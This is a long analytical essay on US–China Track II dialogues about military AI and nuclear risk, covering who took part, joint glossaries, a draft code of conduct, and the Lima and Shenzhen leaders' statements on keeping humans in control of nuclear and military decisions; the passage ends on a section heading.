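The teams were still working on the term when they met in Dubai in November 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) describes a round on a "risk-tiering framework", a scheme for sorting AI risks by level. The experts discussed specific cases and what measures would suit each. They also ran two scenario exercises, one on the threat from non-state groups and one on AI systems that behave inconsistently, and talked about AI in the nuclear field.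 The announcement does not describe the tiers or the cases, so outsiders cannot judge how far the teams got. Three months later, in Munich, the teams returned to risk tiers and loss of control, and also discussed biological security and ways of keeping an AI system's goals in line with human ones.

Chinese participants had suggested sorting things into levels from the start. Fu proposed her five grades of weapon autonomy in 2020, and Xiao and Zhu proposed in 2024 that the teams use public information to classify weapons by autonomy and intelligence. By 2025, however, the teams were sorting the risks of AI in general. These are easier to discuss, because neither country has to reveal anything about its own forces to talk about a risk like terrorism. Edelman names malicious use by non-state groups as a concern that both countries clearly share, and says the dialogue rests on mutual interest,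 not trust. But Meserole says the dialogue began with the problem of two militaries building AI weapons without knowing each other's intentions. Schneider noted in 2025 that Washington had published its policies on military AI, while participants were still waiting for comparable documents from the Chinese side.

Participants also disagreed about whether anyone is about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across the board. Hass said at the 2025 event that the Chinese participants seemed more sceptical. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar on the Chinese team, agreed that current methods would not produce AGI. Dong suggested that Chinese thinkers see intelligence as something one accumulates through experience but never completes, and added that Chinese start-ups need to make money sooner. Xiao objected that experts within China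 argue fiercely about the question. Schneider thought that when AGI arrives mattered less than what leaders believed, because a government that thinks it has such a system may let it make decisions about war.

Hass said in July 2026 that progress over the seven years had been jagged. Some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then the dialogue would suddenly become more productive. All the assessments here, including his, come from participants, and nobody outside the two teams has published a comparable one.

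A collection of five essays from Xiao and her colleagues gives some idea of the Chinese team's current views. It is dated June 2026, shortly after the two governments agreed to resume official talks on AI. The essays are all by Chinese authors, who write that they drew on earlier rounds of the dialogue. Xiao wants experts to concentrate on cyberattacks and biological weapons. She worries that one government will mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, and suggests communication channels for major AI incidents. In his essay on AGI, Lu contrasts an American strategy of concentrating resources on ever better models with a Chinese strategy of spreading AI through the economy, and thinks each is a reasonable bet for the country that made it.

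Two of the essays return to nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua CISS, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He proposes examining nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios step by step to find where AI is dangerous, and then agreeing on red lines. He also wants Britain, France and Russia to accept the principle of human control. He concedes that verification and mutual openness about nuclear forces remain difficult, so he would start with less sensitive subjects.

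Qi Haotian, of Peking University, returns to an old fear that China's retaliatory force is vulnerable. He argues that AI could help a stronger country find a weaker one's nuclear weapons, and that the weaker country might then feel it had to use them or lose them. Chinese participants in the nuclear talks raised the same fear about missile defence. Qi also proposes a familiar remedy, no first use, including a mutual pledge. He was a member of the Chinese glossary group, so he could have raised the argument in the dialogue, but his essay does not show that the two teams debated it.

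## Retired officers and nuclear specialists in the AI talks

The simplest way to find out whether nuclear veterans joined the AI talks is to compare participants' names. In September 2020, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, held an online workshop with CACDA to review the Pacific Forum series of nuclear talks. Roberts wanted the core group of participants from both countries, and his volume names twelve Americans, twelve Chinese and four observers from his own centre at the laboratory. If many nuclear veterans had moved into the AI talks, some of the 24 American and Chinese participants should appear in those talks too.

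The names of participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have to come from several sources. Seven spoke at a public event Brookings held in January 2025: Colin Kahl, Ryan Hass, Chris Meserole and Jacquelyn Schneider from the American side, and Xiao Qian, Dong Ting and Lu Chuanying from the Chinese side. The founders, Fu Ying and John Allen, and the American participant R. David Edelman bring the total to ten. None of the ten is on the Livermore list. Four other people are also absent from it: Melanie Sisson, who contributed to Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance*, a paper by members of both delegations, and Sun Chenghao, Qi Haotian and Li Qiang, who have written for the Chinese team.

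Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) names several members of a Chinese delegation that met Americans by video in February 2025 as part of a separate dialogue. Wang Chao, the president of the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, led the delegation, which included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington; Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of China's cabinet; and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua. None of these four attended the Livermore workshop either.

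That makes eighteen people from unofficial AI talks, seven Americans and eleven Chinese, and no overlap with the nuclear list on either side.

### What the lists leave out

The true overlap could be higher than zero, because both sets of names are small samples. The Livermore workshop had 24 participants, while a single Beijing meeting of the nuclear series could draw more than 80. Nearly 40 people took part in the Munich round of the AI talks in February 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS, and the American glossary acknowledges its experts without naming them.

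The missing people probably also differ from the named ones. Academics and former officials can speak fairly freely at a public event, but a Chinese officer, even a retired one, may have good reason to avoid publicity. Zhu (2021), in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, a Chinese-language report for Tsinghua CISS on the military use of AI, mentions senior military and diplomatic practitioners who voiced concern in the first five rounds about a conflict that neither country intended. Zhu may have meant only Allen and Fu. If he meant others as well, they are the people most likely to have a background in nuclear issues.

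At the Livermore workshop, both sides described the professional and sometimes personal risks of joining anything cooperative while relations were so bad. These risks are a good reason to withhold names, though not every organiser does. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists both delegations to an unofficial dialogue on the digital economy, whose eighth meeting covered AI, semiconductors and mobile networks. Its members mostly discussed commerce and regulation, which presumably carries less risk than discussing weapons.

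Two people on the Livermore list worked close enough to the AI dialogue that they could easily have joined it, but their connections do not show that either did. Yao Yunzhu sat on Tsinghua CISS's academic committee, but she was not among the speakers in 2025, and Fu and Allen do not mention her in their account of the first three rounds. Li Bin, an arms control physicist, taught at Tsinghua. He had earlier run the arms control division of an institute for applied physics and computational mathematics, and had been a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank with a large nuclear programme.

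The nuclear group was interested in the subject. At the workshop, its Chinese members proposed more work on how new technologies affect strategic stability, more tabletop exercises and more joint publications. By then the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had begun at least some of this work, apparently with other people.

### A method that travelled on paper

One working method, compiling a joint glossary, did carry over from the nuclear talks. In December 2021, almost three years before the AI glossaries came out, Zhu suggested that Chinese and American scholars draw on the successful experience of compiling the two countries' nuclear security glossary and work together on a similar one for AI. His suggestion is better evidence than Xiao's recollection in 2025 that the five governments' nuclear glossary had encouraged her team.

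This document cites the earlier practice and predates the two glossaries, which suggests that the method may have passed from nuclear talks to AI talks. It does not prove that the teams acted on Zhu's suggestion, and he had proposed a single glossary. But Zhu was a researcher at Tsinghua CISS and later co-wrote its history of the dialogue, so the idea was at least available within the Chinese team.

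Zhu also thought the task would be fairly easy. Experts from both countries had brought surveys of how scholars at home defined the main AI terms, and he saw few differences overall, though he conceded that the teams clearly disagreed about the scope of some terms. The 2024 glossaries differ much more than his account would suggest. Perhaps the academic definitions were more alike than the official ones the teams later relied on.

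The Chinese team could have learned the method without involving anyone who had worked on the nuclear glossary, because the glossary was a published book that anyone at Tsinghua could read.

### Diplomats and officers who took up AI

One man on the Livermore list, Li Chijiang, does appear in AI talks, though in official ones. He represented CACDA at the 2020 workshop and later led China's delegation to an intergovernmental summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, as an arms control official in the Foreign Ministry, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Neither the United States nor China joined the summit's declaration.

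Li Chijiang did move from nuclear talks to AI talks, but his job may explain the move better than his experience in the dialogue does. China's arms control diplomats routinely deal with military AI. Zhu notes that the disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted the government's position paper on military AI to a UN weapons conference in December 2021. Someone in Li Chijiang's position would have had to deal with AI even if he had never taken part in nuclear talks with Americans.

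The other well-known officials in the AI talks came from elsewhere in government. Fu had been a vice foreign minister, and Allen had commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan. In July 2020 Allen and Darrell West, a colleague at Brookings, published an article on "hyperwar", fighting in which AI speeds up decisions until reactions are almost instantaneous. As Zhu summarises it, they feared that rivals would have too little time to judge a crisis correctly, for example in the South China Sea. Nuclear strategists have long worried about crisis escalation too, but Allen had come to it by thinking about AI in conventional war.

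Among the named Americans, Kahl probably comes closest to having a nuclear background. He had led the Pentagon office responsible for nuclear policy, where Roberts had handled the subject at a lower level a decade earlier. Kahl therefore knew the American position from supervising the policy, but he had not spent years explaining it to Chinese generals in Hawaii. Cui, similarly, would have dealt with nuclear questions as a small part of his job as ambassador.

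These former senior officials moved into AI dialogue, but Track II work is a common second career for such people, whatever the subject. They brought mostly rank and contacts, which don't depend on nuclear expertise.

### Newcomers

Several of the others had built their careers around technology. Meserole directed the programme on AI and emerging technology at Brookings, and now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with the safety of advanced AI. Schneider studies cybersecurity, autonomous technology and the psychology of war. Dong works on technology and on security threats outside the traditional military field. By the time she joined in September 2023, people were already talking about managing the risks of AI, but she kept asking which risks were new. She told the Brookings event that some of the dangers people were highlighting were familiar cybersecurity problems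 that AI had made worse.

Cybersecurity may have been a more important route into the AI talks than nuclear strategy. Lu, for example, studies cyberspace at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, which published a joint report with the Carnegie Endowment in 2021 on cyber threats to nuclear command and control systems. Jiang (2026) describes the report in a policy brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group concerned with nuclear risks. One concern was that a government in a crisis might be unable to tell who was behind a cyberattack and would misjudge it. Jiang adds that American and Chinese experts raised this in Track II talks, but that the two governments' policies did not reflect their points. The joint report makes it more likely that Lu knew nuclear questions well, but it does not show that he worked on them.

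Some organisations have also moved in the opposite direction, from AI to nuclear weapons. Eric Richardson is a lawyer and former American diplomat who worked on China, North Korea and Libya, and led the US team at the UN Human Rights Council from 2013 to 2016. According to ICAS's *Eric Richardson*, a short biography, he is the founding president of the non-profit INHR and leads its mediation work on AI. The biography mentions no nuclear talks, but according to *Ulysse Richard*, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' profile of an INHR researcher, INHR now supports Track II dialogues among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council on the nuclear risks of AI.

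The table sorts some of the named people by their main background. Several could sit in more than one row.

| Main background | Livermore nuclear workshop, 2020 | Talks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and arms control | Brad Roberts, David Santoro, Li Bin, Li Chijiang | Li Chijiang (official talks) |
| Military service | Yao Yunzhu | John Allen, Jack Shanahan |
| Diplomacy and government | Linton Brooks, Zhang Yan | Fu Ying, Cui Tiankai, Colin Kahl, Eric Richardson |
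| Technology and cybersecurity | None evident from the list | Chris Meserole, R. David Edelman, Jacquelyn Schneider, Lu Chuanying, Dong Ting |

The last row shows the clearest difference. Two participants at Livermore came from China's nuclear weapons laboratory, so the workshop had plenty of scientific knowledge, but little that would help with software that learns from data. The AI talks needed people who could explain how such software fails.

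### Jack Shanahan and the talks on autonomous weapons

Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, which was responsible for bringing AI into the armed forces. He had also worked on Project Maven, which used AI to extract information from images. Around 2020, just after leaving the Pentagon, he joined an unofficial dialogue with Chinese experts on military AI. The main account of the dialogue, DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (May 2024), draws on interviews with Shanahan and another former senior US official, who stayed anonymous.

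Chinese researchers had noticed Shanahan's views while he still ran the centre. Zhu cites his public statement in September 2019 that humans would keep control of nuclear launch decisions. Zhu was not entirely reassured, since the Air Force was putting AI into bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Even so, someone like Shanahan would have been useful in the talks, because he could explain what the Pentagon was trying to do and could still reach his former colleagues.

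#### Who convened the talks

DefenseScoop does not name the conveners. The talks were almost certainly not part of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which held its tenth round in Bali only a month after the Thailand meeting. The two dialogues also seem to have different origins. The anonymous official recalls that around 2018 an expert suggested AI as a possible topic "for the series", which implies that the series already existed and had been about something else.

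The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a conflict mediation organisation in Geneva, is the most likely convener of at least the early work. Its *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* describes a two-year consultation, held partly in person and partly online, among Chinese, American and international experts. The American and Chinese participants included academics and former officials with experience in the military, diplomacy, intelligence, weapons design and law. The consultation produced a draft code of conduct, and Shanahan's group was working on one when he joined. The anonymous official also mentions that international experts took part.

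This identification is an inference from similar descriptions. The centre does not name Shanahan, and two groups could have been drafting codes at about the same time. Even if it is right, another organisation could have taken over by 2024.

The Chinese partner in Shanahan's dialogue is harder to identify. Tsinghua CISS is a plausible candidate because it held four meetings on military AI with the Geneva centre in 2024 and 2025. But its *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) describes those meetings as talks between China and Europe, and names Brookings as its partner for talks with Americans, so the Chinese partner may have been someone else. The same document says that the Geneva centre has worked in China since 2008 and presents it as a mediator in violent conflicts. If the centre convened Shanahan's dialogue, this is another AI dialogue that did not grow out of the nuclear talks.

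#### Definitions and a code of conduct

When Shanahan arrived, the participants were working on a set of mutual definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for the military use of autonomous weapons. Shanahan says it took the Americans a while to realise that the Chinese defined a lethal autonomous weapon differently, and that the two sides had been misunderstanding each other. For example, an American might say "system" where a Chinese participant used a word that translates as "platform", which may mean only the aircraft or vehicle that carries a weapon. The differences became clear only when both sides wrote down what they meant.

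The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had the same problem at about the same time, but Shanahan mentions no model, nuclear or otherwise, for his group's definitions. The group may have developed them independently.

The draft code was a test of whether experts from the countries with the most advanced military AI could agree on any principles and limits. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, some participants had attended the UN's long-running meetings on autonomous weapons, and the consultation was meant to get away from the public positions that governments defend there. The organisers also wanted to move early, because armed forces will be much less willing to accept limits on AI once they depend on it.

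The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems* reports that the experts agreed that considering restrictions of this kind could make the systems safer and less likely to start or escalate a conflict. This is much weaker than recommending that their own governments adopt the restrictions.

A voluntary code is attractive for a group with no authority to negotiate, because it doesn't need a parliament to ratify it or inspectors to enforce it. But a promise about what a weapon's software will or won't do would be hard to verify, which is the same objection Americans had raised to a no-first-use pledge.

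#### From principles to accident investigations

The group's later work may partly answer this objection, though neither of the Americans describes it that way. According to the anonymous official, the Chinese participants preferred to begin with broad principles, and the Americans pushed them to work through simulated cases. In one tabletop exercise, a "Green-Land" weapon hits a "Blue-Land" plane and kills its pilot. An algorithm error caused the attack, which Green-Land had not intended.

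The participants soon saw that telling the truth would not help Green-Land much, because in a relationship as tense as that between the United States and China, nobody would believe a government that blamed the software. To be believed, it would need to have already done a great deal of work on safety standards and on making the technology transparent. According to the official, this made the Chinese side realise that principles would not be enough. The exercise is an argument for openness because it gives the weapon's owner a selfish reason to want it, whereas China had never had much to gain from meeting requests for warhead numbers.

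The group therefore moved on to testing and evaluation. Engineers have tested military hardware and software for decades, but Shanahan thought AI different enough to need its own discussion. The official was most hopeful about standards for investigating accidents. Neither country would let the other investigate an accident involving its own forces, so the group tried to set out what a credible national investigation would require. An investigation might begin after a death or the loss of a major asset, such as a tank or a ship. The other country would need confidence that the investigators would find the cause and that the weapon would stay out of service until its owner had fixed the problem.

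This avoids the demand for foreign inspections, which had made no progress in the nuclear talks, but it still requires trust. A government that follows an agreed procedure can still lie about what it found, and if the weapon is secret, the other side would have little to check the report against. An agreed standard would at least make an evasive investigation easier to recognise.

Some of the exchanges were tense. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested that a safety level of 75% would be enough. The astonished Americans asked whether he could really accept a one-in-four chance of an accident, and he responded by asking what the harm would be: "One dead American?" The anonymous official acknowledges that he may have been joking.

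#### Thailand, May 2024

The meeting in Thailand took place in the same week as the first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, or very shortly afterwards. The American participants wanted to finalise their proposed standards for testing and evaluation. They had discussed their plans beforehand with Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices, and were due to meet them again afterwards. Like the organisers of the nuclear talks, they treated these briefings as part of the work. The anonymous official also described a less formal version, in which a former official tells old colleagues about the meeting over a beer and hopes the Chinese participants are doing something similar.

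Both Americans understood that the meetings might be used to gather intelligence. The official assumed that someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans, but did not mind, because an intelligence report might carry their message to Beijing faster. Shanahan said he could be cynical but thought the attempt was worth making. One reason he mentioned was AI in nuclear command and control, though his own expertise was not in nuclear weapons.

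DefenseScoop interviewed both of them before they left and agreed to hold the article until the meeting was over, so their account covers what they hoped to achieve, not whether the Chinese side accepted the standards. They also planned to start on a new subject, the use of generative AI to develop chemical and biological weapons. The official was worried about biological design tools (AI systems that can analyse proteins and propose new ones), especially when combined with a language model. These tools could help terrorists find weapons as well as help researchers find medicines. The official hoped the group would eventually write standards for this too, but doubted that the Thailand meeting alone would produce them.

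## Human control over nuclear weapons: from unofficial talks to leaders' statements

In September 2019, while running the Pentagon's AI centre, Jack Shanahan said publicly that humans would keep control of nuclear launch decisions. The first round of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue took place a month later. Shanahan now credits unofficial talks with making it possible for Biden and Xi to affirm the same principle in Lima in November 2024. He may be right that the talks helped to persuade China, but Washington did not get the idea from them, since he had already stated it there.

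Nobody has published the date when American and Chinese experts first discussed human control over nuclear weapons. At the Brookings event in January 2025, Jacquelyn Schneider gave two slightly different accounts. In one, the teams began with accidents involving conventional weapons, moved on to disinformation, and "eventually" reached the overlap between AI and nuclear use. In the other, her first attempt at scenarios already included that overlap. Fu and Allen's essays of December 2020, written after three rounds, do not discuss AI in the control of nuclear weapons. The earliest dated record of an agreement is the list that Brookings published in the spring of 2024.

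By then the principle was official American policy. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the order itself to the warnings and intelligence that a president sees beforehand. Britain and France made a similar commitment the same year.

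Colin Kahl was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy when the review came out, and soon afterwards he began leading the American delegation to the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. The principle could therefore have passed from American policy into the unofficial talks, though participants usually suggest it went the other way.

### The American request

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the State Department, publicly invited China and Russia to make the same commitment as the United States. He called it "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour", according to the news site Asia Financial. In February China, which had already pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, had urged the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a no-first-use treaty with one another.

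The Americans had probably sought such an agreement before. An Asia Financial headline, citing the South China Morning Post, said Biden and Xi would vow to ban AI in nuclear weapons and drones, presumably at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023. They made no such vow at Woodside. The official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 apparently did not cover nuclear decisions, according to the Reuters report in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

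A few months later, China seems to have declined to accept the principle alongside other countries. The evidence is a reporter's question in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), the transcript of a briefing in Lima by Biden's national security adviser. The reporter said China had refused to sign a document from Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked how Beijing's position had changed. Sullivan did not dispute the premise, but said he could not speak for China's decision-making. When another reporter pressed him, he said the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside but had it now, and that he would leave the press "to fill in the gaps".

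### Three accounts of Lima

Biden and Xi met on 16 November 2024 but issued no joint statement, so the statement on human control appears only in the accounts that each government published separately. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop the technology in "a prudent and responsible manner".

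China published two accounts of the meeting. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) is timestamped 08:28 the next morning. In it, the leaders "stressed" rather than "affirmed" the need for human control. It omits the sentence on military AI and the point about reducing the risks of AI in general, but keeps the passage on international cooperation and "AI for good". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) followed at 12:04, in the name of a spokesperson. It uses "affirmed" and includes both points missing from the first account, in nearly the same terms as the American text.

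The difference between "stressed" and "affirmed" probably means little, since the rest of the nuclear sentence is identical in all three English texts. The omissions mean less because they were temporary. Anyone who read only the first Chinese text could reasonably have concluded that Beijing had refused to say anything about military AI, but that conclusion would have been wrong three and a half hours later.

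The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites reports that Washington had been pushing a reluctant China towards the agreement, and suggests this reluctance may explain why the nuclear line comes so late in the Chinese readout. China does seem to have been reluctant, but the line's position is poor evidence of it. The readout gives Xi's views first, then Biden's, then what they agreed on, so any joint point would have come late.

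The wording is also rather modest. The sentence does not mention AI, so readers have to infer the connection from the sentences around it. "Maintain" implies that humans already control these decisions in both countries, so neither leader was promising to change anything. Sullivan said he did not think there was an imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He was worried about the longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field, and he thought a simple proposition was a good place to start.

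The statement was still a first for China, according to NPR's report in KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Beijing has not dropped it since Biden left office. In October 2026, 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television programme on US–China AI relations, recalled that in Lima the leaders had "confirmed" (确认) human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

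### Shenzhen and the wider promise

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, two months after they had agreed on the incident channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The American account of what they decided about military AI comes mainly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. He spoke of "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's name for AI.

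Bessent described the agreement in three different ways, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone that picks one tank out of a column, while the other two might cover only the offensive the drone is part of. In the first version, Bessent also assumes that AI will be making military decisions.

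Trump was vaguer. On the day of the meeting, he told NBC that both leaders thought it would be good to set at least minimal limits on SI. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026) in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI*, a report for a Hong Kong news site. The next day he announced "joint guardrails" at the White House, according to Frudd (2026) in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous*.

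According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, citing The Guardian, gives a longer version, which adds that they should strengthen communication and coordination for this purpose. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* compares the two governments' accounts and finds no limits on military systems in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's version.

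| Account | Who takes the position | What humans do | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, White House | Both leaders "affirmed" it | "maintain human control" | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Lima, first Chinese text | Both leaders "stressed" it | "maintain human control" | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Lima, second Chinese text | Both leaders "affirmed" it | "maintain human control" | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
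| Shenzhen, Bessent | Both leaders "agreed" | Are "always" involved | "any military decisions", or "major military actions" |
| Shenzhen, Chinese account | Xi tells Trump what the two countries should do | Keep AI "under human control" | AI in general |

The Lima accounts match closely enough to show that the two governments had agreed on a sentence, but the Shenzhen accounts do not. Bessent described a much wider promise than the one made in Lima, but a weaker one, since an officer who only watches a screen is "involved". The Chinese account uses the stronger word, "control", but does not apply it to any military decision. It also reads like something Xi says regularly. At the White House in September, he had called for the development of AI to be "always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Trump had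 already announced by that day that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was.

Bessent's account of the agreement may still be accurate. Leaders often say more in a meeting than their officials publish, and the first Chinese text from Lima left out a point that Beijing confirmed the same morning. But until Beijing also confirms the military part of the Shenzhen understanding, it is safer to treat that part as an American description of a conversation. Bessent said nuclear weapons also came up in Shenzhen, but he did not mention a renewed promise about them. His wording would still cover a nuclear launch, which is a major military action.

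### Who deserves the credit for Lima

Shanahan made his claim in September 2026, in an NPR report published by KPBS as *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*. He said the Lima agreement "was only possible" because Track II participants had spent years quietly discussing the same subject. But when he and a colleague described their own talks in May 2024, six months before Lima, they spoke about autonomous weapons, testing and accident investigations. They mentioned AI in nuclear command and control only as a reason for making the effort. They may have kept quiet about the most sensitive subject, or Shanahan may have had other meetings in mind.

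Kahl was more careful. At the Brookings event he said that keeping humans in control of launch decisions had emerged in the talks as an area of agreement, and that he was proud the two presidents had then "endorsed this principle". This gets the order of events right without claiming that the talks caused the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the dialogue, told the same audience that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". That is hard to believe, because the American glossary came out at the end of August 2024, more than three months after Dean's public request to China.

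The participants have some evidence that their talks contributed to the Lima sentence. Their list of agreements was public about seven months before Lima, and both governments had been hearing from people in the talks. But no participant has published a draft of the sentence or a memo proposing it to either government, or named an official who took the idea from the talks into the negotiation.

Sarah Beran provides this kind of evidence on a different subject. She was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council in 2022, when direct talks between the two militaries broke off after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. By her account in the KPBS report, the administration floated ideas in Track II meetings about the level and topics of renewed military talks. It then negotiated on those ideas through official channels, and Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to resume the talks. Her account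 makes it plausible that something similar happened with nuclear weapons, but the people who claim that it did, unlike Beran, were outside government at the time.

The rival explanation is that both governments already held the position and their officials settled the matter between themselves. The American position is well documented, since Washington had adopted the policy in 2022 and was asking China to match it. The American policy also already used the verb "maintain", though the word is common. There is less evidence that Beijing already agreed, and if it did, its long delay in saying so still needs to be explained.

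One possible reason is that China disliked other parts of the Seoul document. Beijing may also not have wanted to reward Washington while it was resisting American pressure for nuclear talks. And Lima was Biden's last meeting with Xi, so it was a convenient time for a small concession that would help keep relations steady until Trump took over. None of these explanations depends on unofficial talks. But it is also quite possible that Chinese experts, after years of discussing the subject with Americans, helped by assuring their officials that the sentence was harmless. Track II talks are suited to that kind of work, but we can't assume that it succeeded. In the Pacific Forum series, the Chinese experts unanimously favoured official nuclear talks, and the leadership overruled them.

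A dated report from Tsinghua CISS to the Chinese government would largely settle the question if it recommended the statement before Beijing changed its position and a Chinese official remembered using it. An account like Beran's from someone who negotiated the Lima text would be nearly as useful. Records showing that Chinese diplomats had accepted an American draft in return for something else would be evidence against the talks' influence. On present evidence, American officials had the policy first and asked for the statement, and the unofficial talks may have made it easier for China to agree. This evidence does not support the much stronger claim that the statement was "only possible" because of the talks.

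### What the statement leaves open

The Lima statement is not legally binding, and it did not politically bind Biden's successor. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would implement it, he answered, "No, obviously not." Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

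No one can check whether the two countries are complying, either. An inspector would have to examine the software and procedures of nuclear command, which are among each government's most closely guarded secrets. The statement also doesn't provide for notifications or exchanges of information, which might partly substitute for inspection. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones, and Congress has not passed two bills on human responsibility in AI-assisted warfare that a Democratic senator introduced in June 2026, according to Frudd.

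Even full compliance with the Lima statement would allow AI a large part in a nuclear decision. One AI system could interpret satellite data and report that missiles are on their way. Another could work out which enemy launchers to hit and keep that list current, and a third could rank the options and estimate the casualties for each. The president would then have a few minutes to choose. A human would make the decision, as the statement requires, but might have no way to tell whether the first system was wrong. The American policy of 2022 at least calls for a human in the steps that inform the president, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself.

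A recent incident at sea shows how this can go wrong with much less at stake. 央视新闻, citing a September 2026 CNN report, reports that an American intelligence analyst's chatbot misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. US forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer rechecked the intelligence and discovered that AI had helped produce it. Humans were in control throughout, but they nearly acted on the chatbot's mistake. The officer's second check prevented this, and the Lima statement does not call for such a check.

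The Lima statement also does not define "control" or say when the human has to decide. A leader could order in advance that a machine should retaliate if an attack destroyed the capital, and could claim with some justification that a human had made the decision. The Chinese definition in the Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries would rule out such a system because it requires human confirmation just before a strike, but the American definition might not.

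Perry World House sees the main risks in how armed forces build AI into their training, doctrine and routines. It also sees an opportunity there, because much of the technology is commercial. Some of the standards and testing practices are therefore already public, and an agreement could refer to them without exposing a secret programme. Sun Chenghao has proposed going through nuclear weapon systems step by step to look for dangerous uses of AI. This would address the same risks, but it would be much harder than agreeing on one sentence.

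### Why this promise and not no first use

No first use is also a promise that nobody can verify, and the Americans in the nuclear talks gave this as a reason for refusing it. But their government spent 2024 asking China to promise human control over nuclear weapons, which nobody can verify either, so verification can't have been the decisive objection. The effect on Japan and South Korea was probably a bigger one, since a no-first-use pledge would alarm them even if Beijing believed it. A promise of human control wouldn't make allies feel less safe, so Washington gave up nothing by making it.

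China also gave up little. The statement on human control applies equally to large and small arsenals and does not require China to reveal how many warheads it has.

An unverifiable promise is also easier to believe when the government has its own reasons to keep it. A country losing a conventional war might be badly tempted to break a no-first-use pledge, but it would seldom be tempted to let a machine decide on nuclear war, because leaders do not like to give up that kind of power. The Chinese Communist Party would be especially reluctant, since it insists on commanding the army itself.

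However, a government that expects an attack to kill its leaders or cut their communications might want an automatic system to ensure it can still retaliate. China, with its smaller arsenal, has more reason than the United States to keep this option. That might explain some of its hesitation before Lima, though there is no evidence that Beijing has considered such a system. If this explanation is right, China will give up more by keeping the promise as American missile defences improve or AI gets better at finding mobile launchers.

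The promise could pass as an agreement about AI, which must also have helped. China had suspended the official nuclear talks in July 2024, four months before Lima. All three accounts of the meeting put the sentence about nuclear weapons in the paragraph on AI. Sullivan distinguished arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, from efforts to avoid mistakes and miscalculation, and he placed the Lima statement in the second category. Beijing could therefore say something about nuclear weapons without returning to the talks or answering the other American proposals. A no-first-use pledge by Washington could not avoid the nuclear deadlock this way, because it would be only about nuclear weapons.

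## Arms control associations and nuclear organisations that took up AI

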